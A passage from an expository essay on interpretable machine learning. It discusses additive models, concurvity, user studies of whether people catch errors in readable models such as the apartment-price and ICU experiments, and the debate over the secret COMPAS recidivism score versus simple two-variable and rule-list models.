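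The training procedure fits each individual heat map as closely as it can to the data, which often produces irregular contours and sharp local bumps. Koike argues that a practitioner "cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against domain knowledge". Someone who knows about commuting can say whether hires should peak at 8 am on a working day, but probably has no opinion on whether they should dip slightly at one particular combination of humidity and wind speed. A reader could see dozens of such dips in a heat map without knowing which are faults.

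### One hill or valley per pair

Koike proposes a model made up entirely of simple maps. It has no separate one-variable curves, and each map contributes

f(x₁, x₂) = a × exp(−½ (u² / s₁² + v² / s₂²))

where u and v are a point's distances from the centre of the map's hill, measured along the hill's two axes. The number a is the height, and a negative a makes a valley. The hill can lie at any angle, and the widths s₁ and s₂ can differ on the two sides of the centre, so one slope can be steeper than the opposite one. Eight numbers fix the whole shape: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths.

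The computer chooses the pairs during training:

1. Each map starts with two weighted mixtures of all the input variables in place of its two inputs.
2. Over 150 passes through the data, the program gradually forces each mixture to put its weight on a single variable.
3. It then fixes the variable with the largest weight in each mixture and spends another 150 passes refining the hills and valleys. If both mixtures settle on the same variable, the map becomes a one-variable curve.
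4. The program repeats all this from ten random starting points and keeps the model that fits the training data best.

Koike illustrates the result with a three-map model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The first map has a hill at women in first class, the second a valley at older passengers in third class, and the third a hill at women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the maps add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a constant of −0.010. The total is about −1.92 in log-odds, or a 13% chance of survival, and almost all of that total comes from the second map. A reader can compare the second map with historical accounts of how few third-class passengers survived.

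On the bicycle data, 15 such maps achieve about two-thirds of the improvement that EBM gets from its pair terms. Their error is 66.0, about a third higher than the 49.4 of EBM with pair terms. The difference varies by dataset. On California house prices, Koike's model had an error of 0.589, worse than the 0.550 of EBM without pair terms. Adding maps generally improves accuracy, so a developer can choose between a more accurate model and one with fewer maps to read.

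Each map is also a little misleading on its own. Bicycle hires peak twice on a working day, and a hill has only one peak, so the model needs at least two maps to describe the commute, and the reader has to add them up. In the *Titanic* model, the third map adjusts what the first predicts for women, so a reader who looked only at the third would miss most of the effect of being a woman in first class. Koike's ten restarts are another reason for caution, because they show that training can settle on different solutions. Koike leaves open whether different sets of maps could describe the same data equally well.

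### When inputs overlap

That question has troubled users of additive models since the 1980s. Suppose a bicycle dataset contained readings from two thermometers that always agreed, and each extra degree brought four more hires. One model might add four hires per degree on the first thermometer and none on the second. Another might add ten on the first and subtract six on the second. Their predictions would be identical, and all four graphs would be straight lines. But a reader of the second model would see hires fall as the second thermometer's reading rose, and might look for a reason.

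Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when a curve of one input can closely reproduce a curve, or a sum of curves, of other inputs. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, express it in a formula. For two inputs, if h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) throughout the data, then for any number Δ

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

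The training data constrain the sum on the left but cannot determine Δ, so the curves could take any of infinitely many shapes. In the thermometer example, h is the temperature itself, and Δ = 6 turns the first model into the second. The two models would make different predictions if one thermometer broke, which is when someone relying on the graphs would most need them to be right.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, found the same thing in real data. They trained 60 additive models of California house prices that differed only in their random starting values. A district's population and number of households are closely related, and the models' curves for the two largely cancelled each other out. Each curve looks strong on its own, so a viewer has no reason to suspect this. Siems and colleagues warn that people may not notice concurvity in such data unless they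 measure it.

Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the outputs of two curves are correlated. This left the curves for households and population with only small contributions and made the 60 models more consistent, but raised the average error by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty measures only straight-line correlation. In their test with two closely related inputs, the curves still depended on each other in other ways. And if two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

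Dropping redundant inputs has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues used artificial data in which only the first, fifth and sixth of seven inputs directly affected the outcome. A model with those three inputs had an error of 0.528. Replacing the fifth input with the third raised the error only to 0.539, because the fifth was largely a function of the third. Someone looking at the second model's graphs would see a clear curve for an input with no direct effect, and could hardly detect the problem from the model's accuracy.

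### Equally accurate models with different curves

In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues compared four sets of one-variable curves for the bicycle data. Used without pair terms, all four had errors between 99.8 and 100.7 and showed the morning and evening peaks. They differed below about 11 °C, where three of the curves showed hires rising as the temperature fell. The fourth, which came from a model trained with pair terms, did not. Chang and colleagues thought the fourth more plausible, since few people are more inclined to cycle in freezing weather.

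The curves for month also differed. The fourth model showed more hires from June to August, whereas the others showed a strong decline. Warm weather would explain an increase, but Chang and colleagues noted that students away on holiday might explain a decrease. A reader could use general knowledge to doubt one curve but not to decide between the others. Temperature and month also overlap, so some of the difference may come from concurvity.

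*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* by Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compares additive models on ten datasets, one of which is used to predict which of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida will reoffend. Three models were about equally accurate on it, with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Two of them showed a marked effect of race, but the third's graph for race was almost flat. The third model came from a method that tends to neglect all but the few most informative variables. Its curves for variables correlated with race may have absorbed the effect of race. An auditor who saw only that model might wrongly clear it of racial bias.

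Real data cannot show which curve is right, because nobody knows the true one. Chang, Tan and colleagues therefore kept the inputs of several real datasets, generated new outcomes from curves they had chosen, and checked how well each method recovered those curves. They scored the methods from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, across five kinds of true curve. With the pneumonia inputs, the lowest score was 64 for a method that favours flat steps and 4 for one that fits smooth curves. On the real pneumonia outcomes, the two methods had almost the same AUC, 0.853 and 0.852, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed how differently they could distort a curve.

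The same experiments show that sudden jumps, which Caruana advises treating as signs of human decisions, can also come from the method used to draw the graph. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, methods based on decision trees found dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, where doctors probably begin more aggressive treatment. A method that fits smooth curves missed them. But when the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225. A viewer therefore can't tell from the graph alone whether a jump reflects a treatment threshold or the method.

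Different fitting methods do not always disagree. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models of California house prices by four quite different methods. The curves agreed closely where data were plentiful and diverged mainly at extreme values, where data were sparse. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. This is a useful check, but agreement does not show that the data determine the curves. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data barely determine their separate curves. Di Cecco suggests that the methods may agree on these partly because they all prefer smooth shapes.

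*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* samples from the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best one. The researchers drew 100 sets of curves for the intensive-care data. Many followed similar patterns, but some varied. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend giving experts several good models instead of one, so they can see which patterns persist and use their own knowledge to choose among the rest. This makes an expert less likely to trust a curve whose shape is accidental, but it also means reading far more graphs, 560 for ten versions of the pneumonia model.

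## Apartment prices: whether people catch the errors of a two-variable model

A two-variable linear model avoids most of the problems with the bicycle graphs. It has no heat maps or overlapping curves, and anyone can work out its predictions by hand. If seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors, it should help here. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all of them with a model's help.

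### A formula for New York apartments

The researchers collected data on apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. They fitted a linear model to the two most predictive input variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and rounded its parameters:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

They also built a model with eight input variables. It kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The models were about equally accurate, explaining 82% of the variance in prices.

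For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into five groups. Two groups used the two-variable model and two used the eight-variable model. In each pair, one group saw the coefficients (the numbers that multiply the inputs) and the other saw only the prediction. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups with a model got the same advice and differed only in what they could see of the model.

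Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The table shows these two, an ordinary apartment for comparison, and another unusual apartment from a later experiment.

| Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Price from the two-variable formula | Actual price |
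|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,240 | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | None (invented apartment) |
| 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | None (invented apartment) |

The two-variable model would price the 726-square-foot apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, which a one-bedroom home hardly needs. The eight-variable model makes the same error even though it includes bedrooms, because a linear model cannot make the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms.

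### Predicting the model and correcting it

People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw eight did worse than everyone else, including people who saw none.

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two coefficients gave estimates about as far from their model's predictions as people who used the hidden eight-variable model did. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, and on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

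For the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price of $1.5 million than people who did not. All four groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. The researchers suspected anchoring, people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ detectably in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who saw coefficients ended up further from the actual price.

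Predicting a model's output and finding its faults are therefore different skills. Someone who calculates $1,516,000 for the three-bathroom apartment has simulated the model perfectly, even if they don't notice that the price is absurd. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study where people used explanations of a model that identifies birds. A simulation counted as successful if it matched the model's answer, even when the model was wrong. Participants could therefore predict a wrong answer without knowing the bird, and those who recognised it could still fail to foresee the model's mistake.

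People can also correct an error without understanding it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out in the version they published in 2021. Someone who has never seen the formula can think that $1.5 million is too much for a one-bedroom apartment and guess a lower price. The experiments measured only how far people's guesses were from the model's prediction, so they cannot show how many people had worked out that the weight on bathrooms caused the error.

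### The follow-up experiments

New York prices are so high that participants from elsewhere may have had little idea what was reasonable. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided all prices by ten to bring them close to the US median. The results were nearly the same. People who saw the two coefficients simulated the model best but followed it no more closely than others did, and people who saw coefficients corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less. This time the researchers had predicted that last result.

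In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight that each person gave to the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ detectably between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one. More surprisingly, people who saw coefficients this time corrected the model's overpricing of apartments about as well as everyone else.

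The fourth experiment tested whether the people who saw coefficients had failed to notice the odd layouts. All 800 participants used the two-variable model, and half of them saw its coefficients. Half of each group also saw a red note that the two invented apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the note, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices. With the note, both groups corrected the prices more, and the difference between them almost vanished. It was practically zero for the larger apartment and small for the 350-square-foot one, where it could easily have been chance.

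### Overload, anchoring or persuasion

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, saying that people who were busy with the numbers in the model overlooked the numbers describing the apartment. This explanation fits the effect of the note and the third experiment, in which people studied each apartment before any coefficients appeared. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight coefficients had the most information on their screens and made the largest errors on the ordinary apartments.

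The researchers also considered whether people were anchoring on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, everyone wrote down what they thought the model would predict, and could still see this guess when they set their own price. People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's prediction accurately, so their guesses for the odd apartments were too high. People who saw no coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and showing the coefficients still did harm, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

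Information overload does not fully explain the results either. Two coefficients are not much to take in, and if overload were the problem, people shown eight should have corrected fewer of the model's errors on unusual apartments. But the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of variables on these corrections.

Alternatively, the formula may have persuaded people. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants saw the model after each apartment, and those who saw its two coefficients began to make first guesses close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned that a bathroom was worth $350,000 and started to price apartments that way. A person who has adopted the formula may notice three bathrooms and add a million dollars for them. The red note cannot rule this out, because it also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account when making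 predictions. People may have learned from it to distrust the formula as well as where to look.

Either explanation supports the precautions the researchers suggest. Software could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, and hide the model's workings until users request them.

### What the apartment experiments leave out

Catching the error required little expertise. People without a model gave the odd apartments lower prices, so members of the public evidently knew enough to doubt a price of $1.5 million. An estate agent might still have caught the error more often than these lay participants did, but motivation may have mattered more than expertise. Each participant in the first experiment received $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were, so they had little reason to study a formula closely.

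Participants also saw coefficients, not graphs. This makes less difference than it seems for a linear model, since a graph for bathrooms would be a straight line rising by $350,000 per bathroom. The line would not make it any more obvious that a third bathroom is worth less in a small apartment. The curves of an additive model carry much more information than one coefficient, so the result may not apply to them.

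The most serious objection is that nobody asked the participants to audit the model. They were pricing one apartment after another, so they had to notice any fault while thinking about something else. The researchers were looking for a fault, and they found one by reading the coefficients of the same two-variable formula that misled the participants. They saw that the model greatly overvalued extra bathrooms and invented apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been much harder with a black box.

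### Recent experiments on using a model's advice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used different tasks and models, so they test the apartment results only indirectly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) examined whether people would rely more on a model if they saw its logic in visual form. Those who saw it made slightly smaller errors but did not reliably use the model more. People did use the model more when they could adjust its predictions. As in the apartment experiments, seeing how the model worked was not enough to make people follow it, though in this study it seems to have done no harm.

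*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of readable models. It studied concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have names for and then base the final prediction on them. Users can change a concept and see how the prediction changes. Experts made more changes when the model was inaccurate, which suggests they could tell something was wrong. However, only about half of the changes in the expert study were meant to correct errors, and the method works only if users think to probe the model.

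Several studies of other kinds of AI advice suggest that people accept good advice more easily than they resist bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who saw a probability instead agreed with 75.8% of correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

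In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), splitting the advice into its parts changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected wrong advice. When people overrode the AI, which was right 75% of the time, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. These three studies did not test readable models, but they show why better overall performance is poor evidence that people are catching errors, since people may just be accepting more of the correct advice.

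### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to testing an audit. They gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that used US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants saw the graphs of an additive model. The other five saw graphs from SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method that divides the credit for each of a black box's predictions among the inputs. The researchers had tampered with the data to imitate common problems, and asked questions that directed participants to each one. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success.

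| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced by 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two input variables | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions, too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

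The average participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. Spotting the two that most people noticed takes general experience with data more than close reading of a graph. The other four were faults in particular input variables, and the eleven participants caught them 11 times out of a possible 44. The altered ages produced a spike at 38 in the age graph. One person using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

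Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those who saw the additive model answered questions about its graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than those who saw SHAP. This is good evidence that the graphs of a readable model are easier to read than a post-hoc explanation. The researchers also showed about half of the participants displays scrambled so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, and among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP.

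But this scepticism hardly affected people's willingness to use the model. About two-thirds rated it as ready for use, and people who saw scrambled displays rated it about as ready as people who saw the real ones. Few participants mentioned any specific suspicion, though one asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Many relied on the model's accuracy score or on their own experience, and some invented stories to make the graphs seem reasonable.

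A tutorial may not be enough training. Participants in both of these studies had one, yet few in the survey could accurately describe what the graphs showed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports better results with a different explanation tool. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners in that study used the tool successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was before considering any evidence. The paper argues that even experienced users need well-designed tutorials.

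### Doctors reading risk curves

The data scientists were experts in models but not necessarily in incomes. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested people who knew the subject. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital examined eight graphs, four curves and four heat maps, from an additive model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The researchers had chosen half of the graphs because they contradicted medical knowledge.

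After a ten-minute video, the doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the graphs, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% right, the score expected from someone who knows two-thirds of the answers and guesses the rest. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%. The doctors did about as well on heat maps as on curves, unlike the participants in the bicycle study, who had to combine several graphs at once.

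The doctors also decided which graphs to keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. They scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score would have been much higher if they had consistently rejected the four graphs that the researchers considered medically wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their knowledge. The researchers had also found it hard to decide which graphs contradicted medical knowledge. Doctors who understand a graph may therefore disagree about whether to keep it, as the data scientists did when they edited the loan model.

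Two years later, a team at the same hospital audited a model meant for actual use. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that two senior physicians and the model's developer went through 85 graphs in four hours, about three minutes each. The team agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then flagged 33 graphs and removed 18.

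Their best discovery was that the curves gave a lower risk to patients with certain high values on a blood-clotting test. The team traced this to how the hospital used to take the measurement for heart-surgery patients. The hospital had changed the procedure in 2019, so the pattern would not hold for future patients, and the team removed all five graphs based on the test. A chart of how often each value occurred helped them see the change, as did a physician's knowledge of the hospital, which few outside auditors would have had.

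The team also removed all five heat maps, which the training procedure had ranked as the most important terms in the model. They could see what each heat map showed, but they couldn't check it because they didn't know what it meant for a patient. Doctors rarely think about the pairs of measurements that the heat maps plotted, such as age and the variability of a measure of blood acidity.

The physicians noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also trusted the model more when a curve was hard to interpret, even though an auditor has the least reason to trust it then. They kept the age curve despite a peak at 60 that had no obvious explanation.

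They could not tell from the model's accuracy whether they had removed the right curves. The AUC was 0.681 with the 80 curves alone and 0.680 after they removed 13 of them. Nobody had planted faults in this model, so there was no list of known faults to show how many they had missed.

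## COMPAS: a secret risk score matched by two variables

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. American judges and officials have used its scores in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, but defendants cannot examine it the way the hospital team could examine every curve in its readmission model. According to a 2018 Dartmouth announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, COMPAS had assessed more than a million people since 1998. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant.

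### What the company has made public

COMPAS starts from a 137-item questionnaire. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the tool in 2016, reported that some answers come from defendants and others from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two of the questions: whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software produces one score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of a violent one, both from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

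The company's guide for practitioners contains an equation for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

The last three terms are subscales that each combine several answers. The guide lists the questions used in each subscale but does not explain how the answers are combined. It also does not give the values of the weights (w), which may all differ.

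With the weights filled in, this would be a linear model with five inputs, and a defendant could calculate the score by hand. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS came from years of sociological research, not from machine learning. In a reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they add that the company has since described its model as logistic regression on a few transformed variables. However simple its mathematics may be, COMPAS is a black box to defendants because its owner keeps it secret.

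Outsiders have tried to work out the formula from the scores it produces. ProPublica had obtained the scores and criminal records of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and published the data. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age. In the published equation, only the two age terms can lower a score, so the lowest score at each age should belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has nothing else that adds risk. These lowest scores lie on a curve, whereas they would lie on a straight line if the age terms were linear.

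The company replied that its equation was an informal description. ProPublica also had to guess how age entered the score when it concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar histories. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica guessed wrong and that its conclusion fails. They can't confirm their own reconstruction, because only the company can compare it with the real formula.

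### A line on a plane

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS predicted better than much simpler methods. They used the Broward County data and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the records for the next two years.

They first tested people, in an experiment described by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. The 400 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave sex, age, the current charge, and the numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each prediction, participants learned whether they had been right.

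Dressel and Farid then trained their own models. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports the results for logistic regression with seven inputs, and GCN (2018), a government technology magazine, reports those for a model with two.

| Who or what predicts | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, on average | Five facts about each defendant | 62% |
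| COMPAS | Answers from its questionnaire | 65% |
| Logistic regression | Seven variables | 67% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

None of these is very accurate. About 45% of the defendants in ProPublica's data had a new arrest, so someone who always predicted no new arrest would be right about 55% of the time. More complicated models did no better than the one with two variables. Farid told reporters it was "kind of obvious" that young people with many convictions are high-risk.

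The two-variable model can be drawn on a single chart, with each defendant as a dot, age along the bottom and the number of previous convictions up the side. Logistic regression predicts a new offence when the log-odds are above zero, and the points where they equal zero form a straight line. The line slopes upwards to the right because an older person needs more convictions to reach the same predicted risk. The model predicts that only the defendants above the line will reoffend.

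With invented weights, the formula might be

log-odds = 1 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × convictions

The line then passes through zero convictions at age 20, five at 40 and ten at 60. Suppose a 23-year-old and a 48-year-old have three convictions each. The 23-year-old's log-odds are 1 − 1.15 + 0.6 = 0.45, a 61% chance of reoffending, so that dot lies above the line. The 48-year-old's log-odds are 1 − 2.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, a 31% chance, so that dot lies well below it. The 48-year-old would need eight convictions to be above the line.

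Either of them could check this prediction at home and see that the answer for the 48-year-old would change if a clerk typed 8 instead of 3. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which wrong criminal records led to wrong COMPAS scores. They also found many people in Broward County with long records and low scores. The researchers could not recalculate these scores, so they could not tell whether they were mistakes.

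The drawing also makes it easy to object to the model itself. A lawyer would quickly notice that the model gives a conviction from last year the same weight as one from thirty years ago, and a theft the same weight as an armed robbery.

### Three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found an even shorter model for the same county. Their program, CORELS, learns lists of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. The full list for predicting a new offence within two years is:

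1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

In tests on records held out of training, CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, against 66.0% for COMPAS.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest total of training errors plus a fixed penalty for each rule. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so for each opening sequence of rules, the program calculates the best total that any continuation could achieve. If that total is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with that sequence. When no opening sequences remain, it has proved that no other list does better. On data of this size, it usually finds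 the best list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data, the chosen penalty, and lists built from a fixed set of candidate conditions.

A person can read the rules in less than a minute and spot a problem that the proof of the list's optimality does not reveal. The list predicts "no" for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, "yes" when she turns 21, and "no" again when she turns 24, even if her record has not changed. Youth raises the predicted risk elsewhere in the list, so it makes little sense for a woman of 20 to be rated safer than one of 21 with the same record. The data probably contain few women like her, in which case an extra rule would have added more in penalty than it removed in errors.

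More troubling, the list gives a "yes" to every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offence. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and are unsuitable for making policy, since they do not represent causes or how serious different errors are. Rudin and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the CORELS paper, also do not recommend using such a list on defendants, but say that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes. The version they quote has slightly different age bands, 19–20 and 21–22. If each conviction counts as one prior offence, the invented 23-year-old with three convictions gets a "yes" from the original list and a "no" from this version.

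### Six inputs or 137

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, answered Dressel and Farid in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objecting most strongly to the statement that COMPAS used 137 inputs. It said that most of the questions assess defendants' needs and are not used to predict risk, and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

Much of this disagreement may come from what each side counts. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the three subscales in the violence score, and also 26 behind the three in the general score. Counting each subscale as one input gives five inputs for the violence score, including the two ages. Counting the questions gives up to 26 plus the ages, and counting the whole questionnaire gives 137. None of these totals is exactly six. Checking the formula would settle the matter, but the company has not published it.

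If COMPAS does use six inputs, Dressel and Farid were wrong to contrast their two variables with 137. But the company's correction weakens the case for keeping the model secret, because it makes COMPAS look much more like the simple models that match its accuracy.

equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their model on the same sample. This can make a model look better than it is, since a flexible model may memorise accidents in the training data. A model with two weights and a constant has little room to do so with thousands of records, and the CORELS lists did about as well on records they had not seen. The company was on firmer ground in asking for a test on an independent sample, since all these results come from one Florida county.

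It also argued that the similar accuracy speaks well of COMPAS, whose AUC of 0.70 it described as increasingly accepted for tools of this kind. That may be true, but a court choosing between two equally accurate models would still have reason to prefer the one that defendants can check.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

The Broward County results show that the secret score added little or nothing to two public facts in yes-or-no predictions of a new arrest. Small models often match complicated ones on records like these. It is less certain whether they would on another measure or in another place.

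Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results on the original data: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then tried predicting violent offences, for which only 11% of defendants had a new arrest. With so few arrests, accuracy hardly distinguishes a useful model from a useless one. COMPAS and the logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, but so was a rule that predicted no violence from anyone.

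Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well predictions ranked people by risk. On two datasets from other states, they gave their model ten more variables for each person, such as work, education and drug use. Its share of correct predictions barely changed, but its ranking improved. Two variables may be enough for a yes-or-no answer but too few for deciding which people on a long list most need supervision. Information of this kind was also available to COMPAS in Broward County, but it did not make the yes-or-no predictions any better.

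The untrained people did much worse on violent offences, getting 60% right when they received no feedback. Dressel told Scientific American that professionals who make such predictions have experience the online participants lacked. This dispute is about whether courts should use a statistical model at all, and has little bearing on whether the model should be secret.

Matching COMPAS's accuracy does not make the two-variable model fair either. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Equivant rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that its scores were equally accurate for both groups.

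Both can be right. Suppose a model flags 50 of the 100 people in one group as high-risk, and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, 60% of the people it flags are later arrested, as are 30% of the people it doesn't flag.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and later arrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged but later arrested | 15 | 24 |
| Not flagged and not arrested | 35 | 56 |
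| Share of those not arrested whom the model had flagged | 20 of 55, or 36% | 8 of 64, or 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are almost three times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

According to Chicago Policy Review, the two-variable model has nearly the same racial gap as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists and COMPAS also had similar gaps. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was unfair in the same way, by ProPublica's definition. None of these models uses race as an input. If the members of one group are younger or have more convictions on record, more of their dots lie above the line, including those of people who will never be arrested again. A reader can see whom the line affects only if the plot also shows the dots, coloured by group.

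The drawing is even less help with the labels. In these data, "reoffending" means a new arrest, and the researchers could count only arrests in local records. Arrests also depend partly on what the police do. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will collect more arrests and convictions than people elsewhere who behave in the same way. Their dots will be higher on the plane, and more of them will be arrested again. The model will then look accurate partly because policing has distorted its input and its label in the same way. The pneumonia records, which covered only inpatients, had a similar problem.

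Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had processed its two-year data wrongly and kept too many of the people who reoffended. The true rate of new arrests was therefore lower than 45%, and always predicting "no" would have been right more than 55% of the time. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise researchers who use these records as a standard test for algorithms without considering how criminal justice works.

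### Two courts on disclosure

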